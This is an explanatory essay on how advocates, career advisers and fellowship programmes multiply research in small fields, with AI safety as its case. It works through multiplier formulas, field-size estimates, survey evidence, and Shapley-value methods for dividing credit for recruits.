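# Advocates, Popularisers and Career Advisers as Multipliers for Neglected Research Fields

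## What advocates, career advisers and researchers do for a small field

A neglected research field has few people and little money relative to the size of its problem. Some of the people who matter most to its growth do no research in it. They write books about the problem, advise students on careers, run courses and fellowships, or make the grants that pay for these things. The usual name for this work is fieldbuilding, though some funders call it capacity-building. Direct work is work on the problem itself, which in a research field is mostly research. An advocate is anyone who persuades others to work in a field or support it.

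### What makes a field neglected

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks the world's problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are. It judges neglect by comparing problems. Its guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention at about $1 billion, compared with $6–10 billion a year for climate change, although 80,000 Hours considers engineered pandemics potentially more destructive. The guide also estimates that around 1,000 people work on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human intentions and under human control, and that many other AI risks have only tens of people working on each.

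A field can stay small for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Future generations and farm animals cannot vote or buy anything, so politicians and companies gain little by serving them. A problem may be too new to have university departments, or may sound eccentric. But a field may also be small for good reasons, such as that the problem is imaginary or that nobody knows of anything useful to do about it. A low headcount is therefore only part of the case for joining a field, so 80,000 Hours also asks how large and how solvable the problem is.

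### Why one more person can matter more among thirty

Marginal value is what one more person or dollar adds, given the people and money already there. Suppose a car has stalled on a slight slope and two people pushing can't move it. A third gets it rolling. A ninth may be as strong as the third but adds nothing, because the first eight have left no room at the bumper.

Research fields are similar, because early researchers tend to take the most promising questions. In a field of thirty people, some good questions have nobody working on them, so a newcomer can take one up. Once the field has grown to thirty thousand, several groups are probably already working on each good question, and a newcomer who answers one may beat the next group by only a few months.

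One simple model assumes that progress rises with the logarithm of headcount, so every doubling of the field adds the same amount. Going from n people to n + 1 then adds ln((n + 1)/n), which is close to 1/n. That is about 0.033 for a field of 30 and about 0.000033 for a field of 30,000, a thousandfold difference. The exact factor is unreliable, because a tiny field may lack supervisors, shared methods or journals that will take its papers, and its thirty-first member may then get less done than the formula predicts.

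Marginal value differs from counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or programme. Suppose a neighbour drives a commuter to the station in time for the 8:15 train. If a bus would have reached the station by 8:10, the lift did little more than make the journey more comfortable, but if the next bus came at nine, the commuter would have missed the train without it.

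A research post can have a high marginal value because the field badly needs one more researcher, while the person who takes it has a small counterfactual effect because the runner-up would have done the job almost as well. A recruiter's counterfactual effect is likewise reduced by the chance that the recruit would have found the field anyway.

### One student's way into research

A field's pipeline is the series of stages from first hearing of the field to doing useful research in it. Ruth, an invented student, begins a mathematics degree expecting to go into finance.

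A friend lends Ruth a popular book about the dangers of advanced AI. Its author is a populariser, an advocate who reaches a wide audience through books, videos, articles or talks. Most of the book's other readers will carry on as before, but Ruth mentions it to a classmate, who brings her to a weekly reading group. The student who runs the group is a small-scale programme organiser. The group gives Ruth the company of people her own age who are planning careers in the field, which the book could not.

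In her second year, Ruth books a call with a career adviser. She has been putting off a decision until she feels certain. The adviser suggests that she try the work for a summer instead, and introduces her to two people who do it for a living. She takes an online course and then wins a place on a three-month fellowship. The programme organisers have chosen the applicants, found the mentors and rented the desks. A funder pays Ruth's stipend, and quite possibly the adviser's salary too. An experienced researcher supervises her for some hours each week. By the end, Ruth has a short paper, and a research group offers her a job.

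Until that paper, Ruth has produced no research for the field, and other people, including a researcher, have spent time on her. The multiplier argument for recruiting depends on whether that time would have produced more research if everyone involved had spent it doing research.

Real routes are messier. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) collected accounts from people now working on risks from AI. Bergal makes grants for this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and admits to picking the cases partly for effect. The accounts show what each role can do, but not how often it succeeds.

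Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came across ideas about AI safety at 14 through the online fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. At university he still thought the field was "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. In a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist and put him in touch with people working in the field. He nearly took a job at a trading firm, but spent a year on internships instead and then joined the AI company Anthropic.

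Marius Hobbhahn's route was slower. Someone handed him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, but he began research on the subject only in 2022, with a personal grant. He told Bergal that the grant mattered because it left him with "no excuse anymore". After a fellowship in 2023, he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The same accounts show that a real influence can have a small counterfactual effect. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety brought her own interest forward by perhaps six months. If that were their only effect, those friends would deserve credit for half a year of her career. But Brewer added that the earlier start led to a summer fellowship, and nobody can say with confidence what would have happened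 if she had started later.

Few people have only one role. A professor who publishes papers may also train dozens of students. Ryan Kidd took part in an early round of the MATS fellowship programme as a budding researcher, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve it, and has helped run it since late 2022.

### Two meanings of "advocate"

Writers on these subjects use "advocate" for two different jobs. One is the job just described, persuading people to enter or support a field. The other is persuading lawmakers and officials to pass or block particular rules, and "policy advocate" is the clearer name for it. A recruiter succeeds when a capable person starts doing useful research, but a policy advocate succeeds by getting a bill changed, and may help a field a great deal without adding any researchers to it.

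The number of people working in AI safety advocacy is a poor measure of how many recruit for the field, because most of them do other work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), a widely used count of people in AI safety, labels nine organisations "advocacy", with 79 full-time staff between them. They include Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign for government limits on AI development, and the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario written for general readers. MATS, which exists to train new researchers, is listed in the technical research table with 20 staff. 80,000 Hours appears in neither that table nor the one that includes the advocacy organisations.

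The jobs partly overlap. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a Californian bill on AI safety that set off wide public discussion and probably introduced many policymakers to the field's main concerns.

### AI safety as a case

AI safety is the effort to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Technical work includes trying to understand what a model's internal computations are doing (interpretability), trying to make models behave properly even when users set out to trick them (robustness), and testing models for dangerous abilities (evaluations). Non-technical work covers laws, standards, international agreements and public understanding.

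The mixture has changed quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted the field's papers by topic and found that *Whose Safety?*

The largest category of safety papers in 2020, interpretability and the general understanding of models, shrank from 55.9% of the total that year to 32.5% in 2025. Robustness, defence, limits on capabilities and the study of threats together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Some of the yearly samples hold fewer than 50 papers, so the early percentages may be rough, but the shift is too large to be noise. This matters to recruiters because people can still be reading a book after the field has moved on from the research it describes. A student drawn to the theory of ideal agents by an older book will find that most of the field now works on large language models.

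Four organisations do much of the recruiting, training and funding:

- 80,000 Hours publishes career guides, a podcast and a job board and advises people one to one; in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* (2025) it announced that it would put its new effort into advanced AI.
- BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find work in the field.
- MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that places new researchers with experienced mentors, and has supported several hundred since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026).
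- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work; its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

### How large the field is

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017. By January 2023, Benjamin Hilton had raised the organisation's estimate from 300 to 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). McAleese also estimated 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical work, and 1,100 for 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one.

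If "a few dozen" means about 36, the field grew by roughly 50% a year between 2017 and 2025. McAleese's fitted curves give much slower growth, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Part of the gap arises because the model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since the year it was founded. It therefore counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, which makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. The jump from 400 to 1,100 overstates growth because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

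The figure of 1,100 is probably too low as well. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. This method misses people who work on safety somewhere without a safety label. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number of current technical staff might be 50–100% higher than the estimate.

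BlueDot's results suggest the same. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the field had only 1,100 people, almost all of them would be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger, or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more loosely, or both.

There is no newer organisation-by-organisation count. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that the people working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, number "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He based this on his knowledge of the organisations, and mentioned newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned but not published. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, expect fellowships to train around 2,000 AI safety researchers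 in 2026, though not all of them will stay. A total in the low thousands is therefore a better guess for late 2026 than 1,100.

It is harder to determine how much of this growth recruiters caused. 80,000 Hours credits them with much of it and attributes the rest to public interest in AI, which surged when capable language models arrived, but it is a recruiter itself and hardly neutral. It also says the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff. If so, AI safety has become more neglected relative to the industry whose risks it studies, even though its headcount has multiplied.

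## Why recruiting researchers might do more than being one

A researcher contributes one career to a field. Someone who persuades an equally able friend to join adds a second, and the persuading may take only months. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, have debated this reasoning since at least 2012. Career advisers and funders in AI safety still rely on it.

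### Wage's two years

*The haste consideration*, a post Matt Wage (2012) wrote for the 80,000 Hours website, is an early version of this argument. Wage was writing about effective altruists, but the same steps apply to a research field.

Wage starts by estimating how long an altruist would need to convince one other person who is at least as effective at improving the world. Wage thinks most people could do this in less than two years if they put all their effort into it and were strategic, but gives no evidence for the figure.

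Wage then compares two worlds. In the first, the altruist does nothing useful for two years and then spends the rest of their life improving the world. In the second, the altruist spends those two years recruiting one such person and then stops altogether. Wage assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The recruit starts work when the idle altruist would have started and does at least as much good from then on, so two years of recruiting achieve at least as much as the altruist's whole later career.

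Many people object that the idle altruist might go on to recruit ten others. Wage replies that the recruit is, by assumption, at least as good as the altruist at improving the world, and so will do something at least as valuable as recruiting ten people. The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on that assumption. For a research field, the recruit would have to be as good a researcher and recruiter as the advocate, stay as long, and have had nothing useful to do otherwise. Two years seems a short time to find and convince such a person.

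Wage concluded that recruiting is a good standard for judging any other altruistic activity. Wage also concluded that the next two years may matter more than any later two, so it is a major drawback if a career requires several years of study with no altruistic work. This second lesson fits research poorly, because most recruits have to study before they can contribute anything.

Wage's altruist is idle for part of each world, so the comparison doesn't show how much a real career would gain. Someone who does research for a whole 40-year career produces 40 years of it. Someone who first spends two years recruiting an equally productive researcher, after which both do research for 38 years, is responsible for 76 years, or 1.9 times as much. But the two years of recruiting produced 38 years of research in place of two, which is a multiplier of 19. Both numbers describe the same choice, so a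 multiplier is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers the whole career or only the time spent recruiting.

Nine years later, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that no effective altruists seemed to believe Wage's argument any more. Carey mostly attacked the claim about haste, and the claim that recruiting can do more than research has lasted better.

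### Bergal's two premises

Bergal restated that claim in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, without Wage's figure of two years. If a person spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life, instead of spending that time on direct work, they almost double their lifetime impact. Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to convince people of similar talent.

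Most of Bergal's evidence is about persuasion. Bergal argues from surveys and interviews that easy-to-run programmes often change people's career choices, even though one might expect those choices to be too chaotic for anyone to influence much.

Bergal has no rigorous way to compare the value of capacity-building with that of direct work. But Bergal thinks many recent hires at the larger AI safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams and the UK's AI Security Institute, could found or help to start a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. In 2021 Bergal split the working week between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, then moved entirely to capacity-building because that team seemed several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. Bergal now thinks the opportunities for technical grants have improved a lot, so the advantage may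 have shrunk.

Bergal funds this work for a living, so it helps that the essay includes opinions from people who don't. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical AI safety organisation Redwood Research, didn't know how many of those hires could do such a job, but thought that anyone who could should strongly consider it. He found it "very unclear" whether MATS or Redwood had the better approach to increasing technical research, and said that a rule of thumb against joining MATS in its early days would have turned out badly.

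Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue capacity-building, but wanted researchers to do more of it alongside their research. A researcher who mentors a student for two hours a week loses little research time, and may be more persuasive because they still do research.

Bergal looks for full-time recruiters who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject. A brilliant or middling mathematician may have all or none of these abilities, so the people who should recruit full time are not simply the worst researchers.

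### The multiplier as a formula

Both versions of the argument are special cases of one formula:

M = (N × Δp × q × T) ÷ D

- M is the multiplier.
- N is the number of people the advocate reaches.
- Δp is the average change the advocate makes to their chance of joining the field.
- q is the quality of the recruits' research relative to the advocate's, including how relevant it is to the problem.
- T is the number of years of research each recruit does before leaving.
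- D is the research the advocate gives up, measured in years of the advocate's own work.

In Wage's example, an altruist with a 40-year career gives up two years of work to recruit one person. This raises that person's chance of joining from 0 to 1 and adds 38 years of work of equal quality. The formula gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 38 ÷ 2 = 19, as before.

Ines, a hypothetical researcher of ordinary ability, leaves research for two years to teach a university course about her field. Of her 120 students, nine later become researchers in the field, but six of them would have done so anyway. The course therefore raises the chance of joining from 5% to 7.5%, adding three recruits. On average, they are half as productive as Ines and stay for six years, so they add 120 × 0.025 × 0.5 × 6 = 9 years of research at her level. She gave up two years, so her multiplier is 9 / 2 = 4.5.

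Ines breaks even when M equals 1. With everything else unchanged, that requires a Δp of 2 ÷ (120 × 0.5 × 6), or about 0.56 percentage points, which amounts to two-thirds of one extra recruit. She would also break even if the course accounted for about 7% of each of the nine careers. 80,000 Hours reasons this way about BlueDot, supposing that its courses made each graduate now in the field about 10% more likely to join.

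Doubling any of the four inputs on the top line doubles the multiplier, so their relative importance depends on how wrong Ines could be about each. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. All the ranges are invented.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Multiplier across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 120 | 100 to 140 | 3.75 to 5.25 |
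| Change in chance of joining | 2.5 points | 0.25 to 5 points | 0.45 to 9 |
| Relative quality | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 9 |
| Years they stay | 6 | 2 to 12 | 1.5 to 9 |
| Own research given up | 2 years | 1.5 to 2 years | 6 to 4.5 |

How much the course changes a student's chance of joining affects the answer most, and it is the only input that can push Ines below break-even by itself. She can't observe this effect, because although she has a register of her students and can ask the nine, years later, whether they are still in research, she can't find out what they would have done without the course.

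Several smaller shortfalls together would be just as bad. If the course raised the chance by one percentage point, and the recruits were 0.3 times as productive as Ines and stayed three years, the multiplier would be 0.54.

The formula also leaves out other people's time. Suppose a senior researcher, twice as productive as Ines, spends two months supervising each of the three extra recruits. The field loses the equivalent of one year of Ines's research, and her multiplier falls to 4. Recruits may also displace runners-up who were nearly as good. However, 80,000 Hours thinks the gap between first and second choice is often large in AI safety, where a job may attract hundreds of applicants but few the employer wants to hire.

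Relevance is easy to overlook because a recruit working on the wrong problem still looks like a success. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations and training programmes, whose work has multiplier effects. One commenter replied that such effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because recruits tend to drift from the right problem to an easier, useless one, and accused MATS of letting this happen. Anyone who agrees will put q close to zero for many MATS graduates, and training more of them won't make up for that.

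### When talent is very unequal

Ines's average of 0.5 doesn't show how much researchers differ. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of academic work, estimates that the top tenth of workers in many ordinary jobs produce around a quarter of all output. For measures such as scientific citations, income and startup profits, the top tenth account for between a third and nearly all of the total.

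Some of that inequality doesn't help a recruiter choose people. A paper can attract citations because others have already cited it. Luck also makes past results unequal, as in a lottery, where a few people win huge sums but nobody could have predicted who. The review concludes that differences in future output are probably smaller than past records suggest, but still large in some fields, and that the evidence that they can be predicted is clearest in science. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

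Suppose one of Ines's 120 students would be ten times as productive a researcher as Ines. If this student joins because of the course and stays six years, the field gains the equivalent of 60 years of Ines's research, twenty times the three years an ordinary recruit adds. Even if the course raises the student's chance of joining by only ten percentage points, the expected gain is six years, two-thirds of what all three ordinary recruits add together.

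With talent this unequal, Ines should calculate Δp × q × T for each student and add up the results. Using averages would give the wrong total if the strongest students respond differently from the rest, and they may well do so. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people often have high standards and good alternatives, and may be easier to put off. If a clumsy course lowered the exceptional student's chance by ten points, it would cancel two-thirds of the gain from everyone else.

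Unequal talent also makes results hard to interpret. If ten organisers each raise one such student's chance of joining by ten percentage points, on average one of the ten students joins as a result. The other nine organisers see no result, although all ten efforts had the same expected value.

If Ines is the exceptional one, ten times as productive as before, and her students are unchanged, their relative quality falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The multiplier drops to 0.45, and she now needs nearly seven extra recruits to break even. Carey similarly advises top students who might become distinguished academics or policymakers to limit the time they spend on recruiting.

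But an exceptional researcher may attract exceptional students. If Ines's reputation brings in people half as good as she is, her multiplier is back at 4.5. She may be able to recruit them without leaving research. 80,000 Hours suggests that for people with an outstanding position in direct work, that work can also be their best chance to build the field, as long as they put effort into teaching and mentoring.

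### Growth that levels off

If everyone in a movement takes two years to recruit one equally effective person, and each recruit does the same, the movement doubles every two years, or grows by about 41% a year. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Brian Tomasik tested this kind of reasoning on the past. Suppose a movement in the 1970s was growing by 50% a year. One year of work in 1975 would then be as important as 58 years of work in 1985 and almost 192,000 in 2005. Tomasik allows that a founder such as Peter Singer, whose writing helped to start the modern animal-rights movement, might have had an effect on that scale. But he thinks such cases are extremely rare, and presumes that the movement would have emerged without Singer.

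Growth that looks exponential usually follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening as the movement approaches saturation. In Tomasik's example of 23 periods, a quantity starts at 1, climbs through 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, and stays at 50 for the remaining fifteen periods, for a total of 884. If it starts at 2 instead, everything happens one period earlier, there are sixteen periods at 50, and the total is 933. The head start adds only 5.5% to the total, though someone living through the early periods, when the quantity almost doubles each time, may conclude that it doubles the total.

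This is a strong objection to Wage's claim about haste, but a weaker one to recruiting. If we treat Tomasik's numbers as researchers and his periods as years, the head start took one extra researcher in the first year and added 49 years of research. That is small compared with 884, but very large compared with the one year of research that the same person could have done instead.

The 49 years are worth less than they seem, because the head start in effect swaps a year with one researcher for an extra year with 50, when researchers have probably already taken the best questions. If yearly progress rises with the logarithm of headcount, as in the simple model of marginal value, the head start adds ln 50 − ln 1, or 3.9. An extra person who only did research in the first year would have added ln 2 − ln 1, or 0.69. Recruiting still adds more, but less than six times as much instead of 49 times.

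Tomasik makes an exception for a field with a deadline. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrives while a movement is still growing steeply, the movement never reaches its plateau, and haste matters almost as much as Wage thought. If the example ends after five periods, the head start raises the total from 28 to 51, a gain of 82%.

A deadline also shortens the time recruits have to work. A commenter on Bergal's essay who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 guessed that perhaps half of the people entering AI safety in the following year would always lag behind the best AI systems at research. On that view, an advocate should spend less effort on people who have only just heard of the field. For Ines to break even, her three recruits each need to do sixteen months of useful research, which leaves little time for long training.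 One reply to the commenter said that newcomers, including some university students, often become useful in less than a year. Another commenter thought that most of the good done by people in AI safety comes from helping others understand the situation, but that kind of help matters less to a field that is short of research.

Carey had seen growth level off in practice. The effective altruism movement grew by more than 50% a year around 2010, but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020, and Carey reported similar patterns in AI safety. AI safety has since grown fast again, after capable language models made far more people willing to listen. When growth slows, a recruiter may have reached everyone who could ever be interested, or more people may become interested in later years.

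### The easiest recruits come first

Even in a growing field, one person's recruiting tends to get harder. Carey found it much easier to recruit close friends than other friends, and easier at university than afterwards. The people who did the most good because of Carey's influence were among a couple of best friends from school and some friends from a local discussion group. Those early efforts looked potentially far more valuable than Carey's direct work, while later ones made some difference, but less than the direct work did. Carey roughly guesses that the best amount of recruiting is one month full-time for some people and a year for others.

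Ines can use the formula to decide when to stop if she applies it to each year separately. Suppose her course produces two extra recruits in its first year, one in its second and, if she carries on, 0.3 in a third. Each recruit is still worth three years of research at her level, so her multiplier is 6 in the first year, 3 in the second and 0.9 in the third. She should go back to research after two years because the third year's multiplier is below 1, even though the average over all three would be 3.3.

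An organisation can delay this decline longer than a person can, because a university admits new students every year and a fellowship can advertise to strangers. Kidd reported that applications to MATS from mentors were growing 1.5-fold a year, and those from would-be researchers even faster. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

People disagree about whether the quality has held up. One commenter told Kidd that the typical participant had clearly got worse over recent rounds, and that half of the participants could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd thought this was wrong and cited rising mentor ratings and programming test scores. The commenter replied that these mostly measure skill in machine learning, not the skill in question. Two people with the same data could therefore enter very different values of q for the same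 graduates.

### When priorities change

A recruiter may come to think that the field should work on something else, and the recruits may disagree. Carey saw this among effective altruists. The movement had told its members that their task was to help answer a question rather than follow a fixed set of beliefs. Their habits still became hard to change, and when its leaders moved to what they thought were higher priorities, members complained that the new message didn't represent them.

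A commenter, AGB, replied that this could be an argument for recruiting. Suppose someone in 2015 can spend a year either working on cause P or recruiting, and expects recruiting to produce two years of work by others. By 2020 this person has switched to cause Q, which now seems ten times as valuable, but only 25% of the recruits have followed. The expected two years of work have become six months on Q, which are worth five years on P, so recruiting has still done five times as much good as the year of direct work would have.

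Unlike a year already spent on P, recruits can be redirected to Q. With these numbers, recruiting matches the year on P if only 5% of the recruits follow to Q, even if the others count for nothing. AGB leaves out the recruits who stay with P, but their work has some value too. If 75% of the recruits stay, they add a year and a half, bringing the total to 6.5.

Carey accepted much of this and said it had changed his thinking, but still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty. In his experience, recruits change their views only a little. Recruiting also makes recruiters less likely to change their own minds, and takes time they could have spent finding out whether Q is better than P. AGB's example assumes that the recruiter discovers Q whatever happens. If a year of research would have led to Q sooner, that year of direct work would have been worth more than a year of work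 on P.

### If everyone recruited

If recruiting researchers does more than being one, each new recruit should apparently become a recruiter too, and nobody would do any research. Effective altruists have called this the "meta trap", where "meta" means work that promotes other work.

In the formula, T is the number of years spent on research. A recruit who only recruits has a T of zero and contributes only if people further along the chain do research. A field made up entirely of recruiters therefore has a multiplier of zero, however fast it grows.

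Errors in estimates also multiply along long chains. A funder may pay for a programme that trains student organisers, who run groups whose members may become researchers. If the estimates for three links in this chain are each 50% too high, the estimate for the whole chain is about 3.4 times the true value.

The philosopher Toby Ord responded to the pyramid scheme charge in comments on Wage's post, which Tomasik reproduces. A pyramid scheme pays members from the contributions of those who join later, so it collapses when recruits run out. Recruiting for a cause gives earlier members no such private benefit. Ord compared it to Google, whose founders would have been foolish to spend all their time writing code and never hire other programmers, or people to do the hiring. But he agreed that a group that only recruited would not grow much, because few people would want to join it. He suggested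 that perhaps half of an organisation's time should go to the work itself.

Whether one more person should recruit depends on how many already do. In the Global Priorities Project's *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt calls it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work, and says direct work also attracts people by showing that there is something useful to do. As a field adds recruiters, fewer of the remaining candidates are easy to recruit and supervisors have less room for newcomers, so each additional recruiter has a lower multiplier. The field has enough recruiters when that multiplier reaches 1. If the field's work has a deadline, recruiting should stop some time before it, because later recruits wouldn't have time to do research.

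By headcount, AI safety seems a long way from the trap. Fellowships may train about 2,000 researchers in 2026, while Kairos and Constellation expect only around 300 fellows in non-research roles, according to 80,000 Hours. Even people trained as recruiters tend to leave for research. Most participants so far in Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university groups have gone on to research roles. Recruiting has a larger place in funding, since Bergal's team makes up a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking capacity for AI. Despite this funding, recruiting jobs are still hard to fill. IAPS, an AI policy organisation, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

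## How to estimate how much research an advocate adds

Ines, the hypothetical researcher who taught a university course about her field, could count the nine students who became researchers but couldn't tell which three did so because of her. Real recruiters have the same problem, and they usually have no class register to count from. Estimating how much research they add means finding the people they influenced, dividing the credit for each career among everyone who helped, and converting the credited careers into years of research. People in AI safety have tried all three steps, with more guesswork at each one.

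### Asking people what brought them in

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had led them to their work. All of them worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Some were staff at AI companies or at research, policy and fieldbuilding organisations, and others were promising people early in their careers. Each respondent named the four things that had most influenced their career, without a list to choose from. These are some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*:

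| Influence | People naming it in their top four | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's early online course | 5 | 2% |

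Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites this result as evidence that fieldbuilding works.

It is some evidence, but the 60% is a share of respondents, not of the credit. Someone who lists a student group alongside "my partner" and "inherent curiosity" counts as much towards the figure as someone whose career is entirely due to the group. If every respondent gave four answers, there were 1,316 answers, and university groups received 6% of them. If each answer counts as a quarter of a career, the groups get credit for about 20 careers instead of 82, and 80,000 Hours for 16 or 17 instead of 66.

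The sample also favours fieldbuilders. Bergal says the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through fieldbuilding organisations, whose contacts are more likely than most to have taken part in such programmes. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, so the low scores for MATS and BlueDot's course are weak evidence of what those programmes do now.

Coefficient Giving also had a stake in the answer, since it wanted to know whether its own grants had worked. Respondents knew who was asking, and some may have hoped for a future grant. Bergal's team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but the published percentages appear to be uncorrected.

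An earlier survey shows how much prompting people with a list can change their answers. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, offered 242 people $200 to complete a survey of about three hours, and 217 did. Respondents first described in their own words what had influenced them, and later rated a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second in the list ratings, but 13th or 15th in the free answers. Among 50 respondents examined more closely, about a fifth chose a top influence from the list that they had left out of their own top four, and ranked it above one they had included.

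The 2023 figures come from a question without a list, so this should affect them less. The open-ended answers from 2020 also showed that much of what shapes a career can't be credited to any programme. About 62% of the 867 answers named something other than a particular person, organisation, work or meeting place, and many of these were things like a supportive family or an open mind.

More seriously, both surveys went mainly to people who had already entered the field or were on their way. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". If 82 respondents credit a university group, those groups could have had 200 members in total or 20,000. Ines's calculation requires the change in each student's chance of joining, which can't be worked out without knowing how many group members chose other careers, such as banking, and how many similar students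 joined the field without a group.

### Six claims to one career

Even with a perfect list of influences, an evaluator would still have to divide the credit among them. The fullest account Bergal collected is Neel Nanda's. The fan-fiction novel he read at 14 led him to effective altruism and to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people from the community. At Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group and began to feel that perhaps his career should reflect all this. He had the call with 80,000 Hours in his second year.

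After graduating, Nanda planned to take a master's degree, but the pandemic made that unappealing. He instead did three internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at DeepMind and at CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. He describes his theoretical work at the Future of Humanity Institute as "kind of useless impact wise", but by the end of the year he could see that AI safety offered real jobs that he could do. At Anthropic his mentor was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. Nanda found that the work suited him very well, and he thinks he was almost bound to stay from then on.

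The novel, the camp, the student group, the career call, the internships and the mentor all influenced Neel Nanda. Suppose he would have gone into finance if any one of the six had been missing. The novel's author could then truthfully claim that his whole career depended on the novel, and the people behind the other five influences could make the same claim about theirs. Adding up these claims would give six careers instead of one. A funder who had paid for four of the six influences could report four new researchers.

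Nanda doesn't say that every step was necessary. He already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to, and says he had only lacked the initiative to contact them. Without the call, he might have written to them a year later or not at all.

Leave-one-out credit gives each helper their full counterfactual effect. Ruth, the invented mathematics student, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose her research career would last ten years, and only the reading group and the career adviser affect her chance of having one.

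| Help Ruth receives | Chance she becomes a researcher | Expected years of research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| Reading group only | 30% | 3 |
| Adviser only | 20% | 2 |
| Both | 60% | 6 |

With both the group and the adviser, Ruth's expected research is six years. Without the group it would be two, so the group's leave-one-out credit is four years. Without the adviser it would be three, so the adviser's credit is three years. The credits add up to seven years, but the group and the adviser together raised the total by only five, from one to six. The extra two years appear because each makes the other more effective, and that benefit is counted in both credits.

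The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the total without counting anything twice. It takes every order in which the helpers could have arrived, works out what each one adds on arrival, and averages those amounts for each helper. If the group comes first, it adds two years and the adviser then adds three. If the adviser comes first, the adviser adds one year and the group then adds four. The group's share is the average of two and four, and the adviser's is the average of three and one, so the group gets three of the five years and the adviser gets two.

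Leave-one-out credit can also be too low. If the group and the adviser do much the same job, so that having both gives Ruth only a 35% chance, the group's leave-one-out credit is 1.5 years and the adviser's is 0.5, a total of 2 years, though together they added 2.5. Their Shapley shares are 1.75 and 0.75 years. As the EA Forum's *Shapley values* notes, the shares always add up to the total, and helpers who contribute the same amount get the same credit.

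Funders should not always use leave-one-out credit. In the first table's example, suppose that running the group takes 3.5 years of research away from the field and employing the adviser takes 2.5. Two funders who each rely on leave-one-out credit will both go ahead, because the group's credit is four years and the adviser's is three. The field then gives up six years of research to gain five. If the funders used the Shapley shares of three and two years, both would refuse, which is the right decision here.

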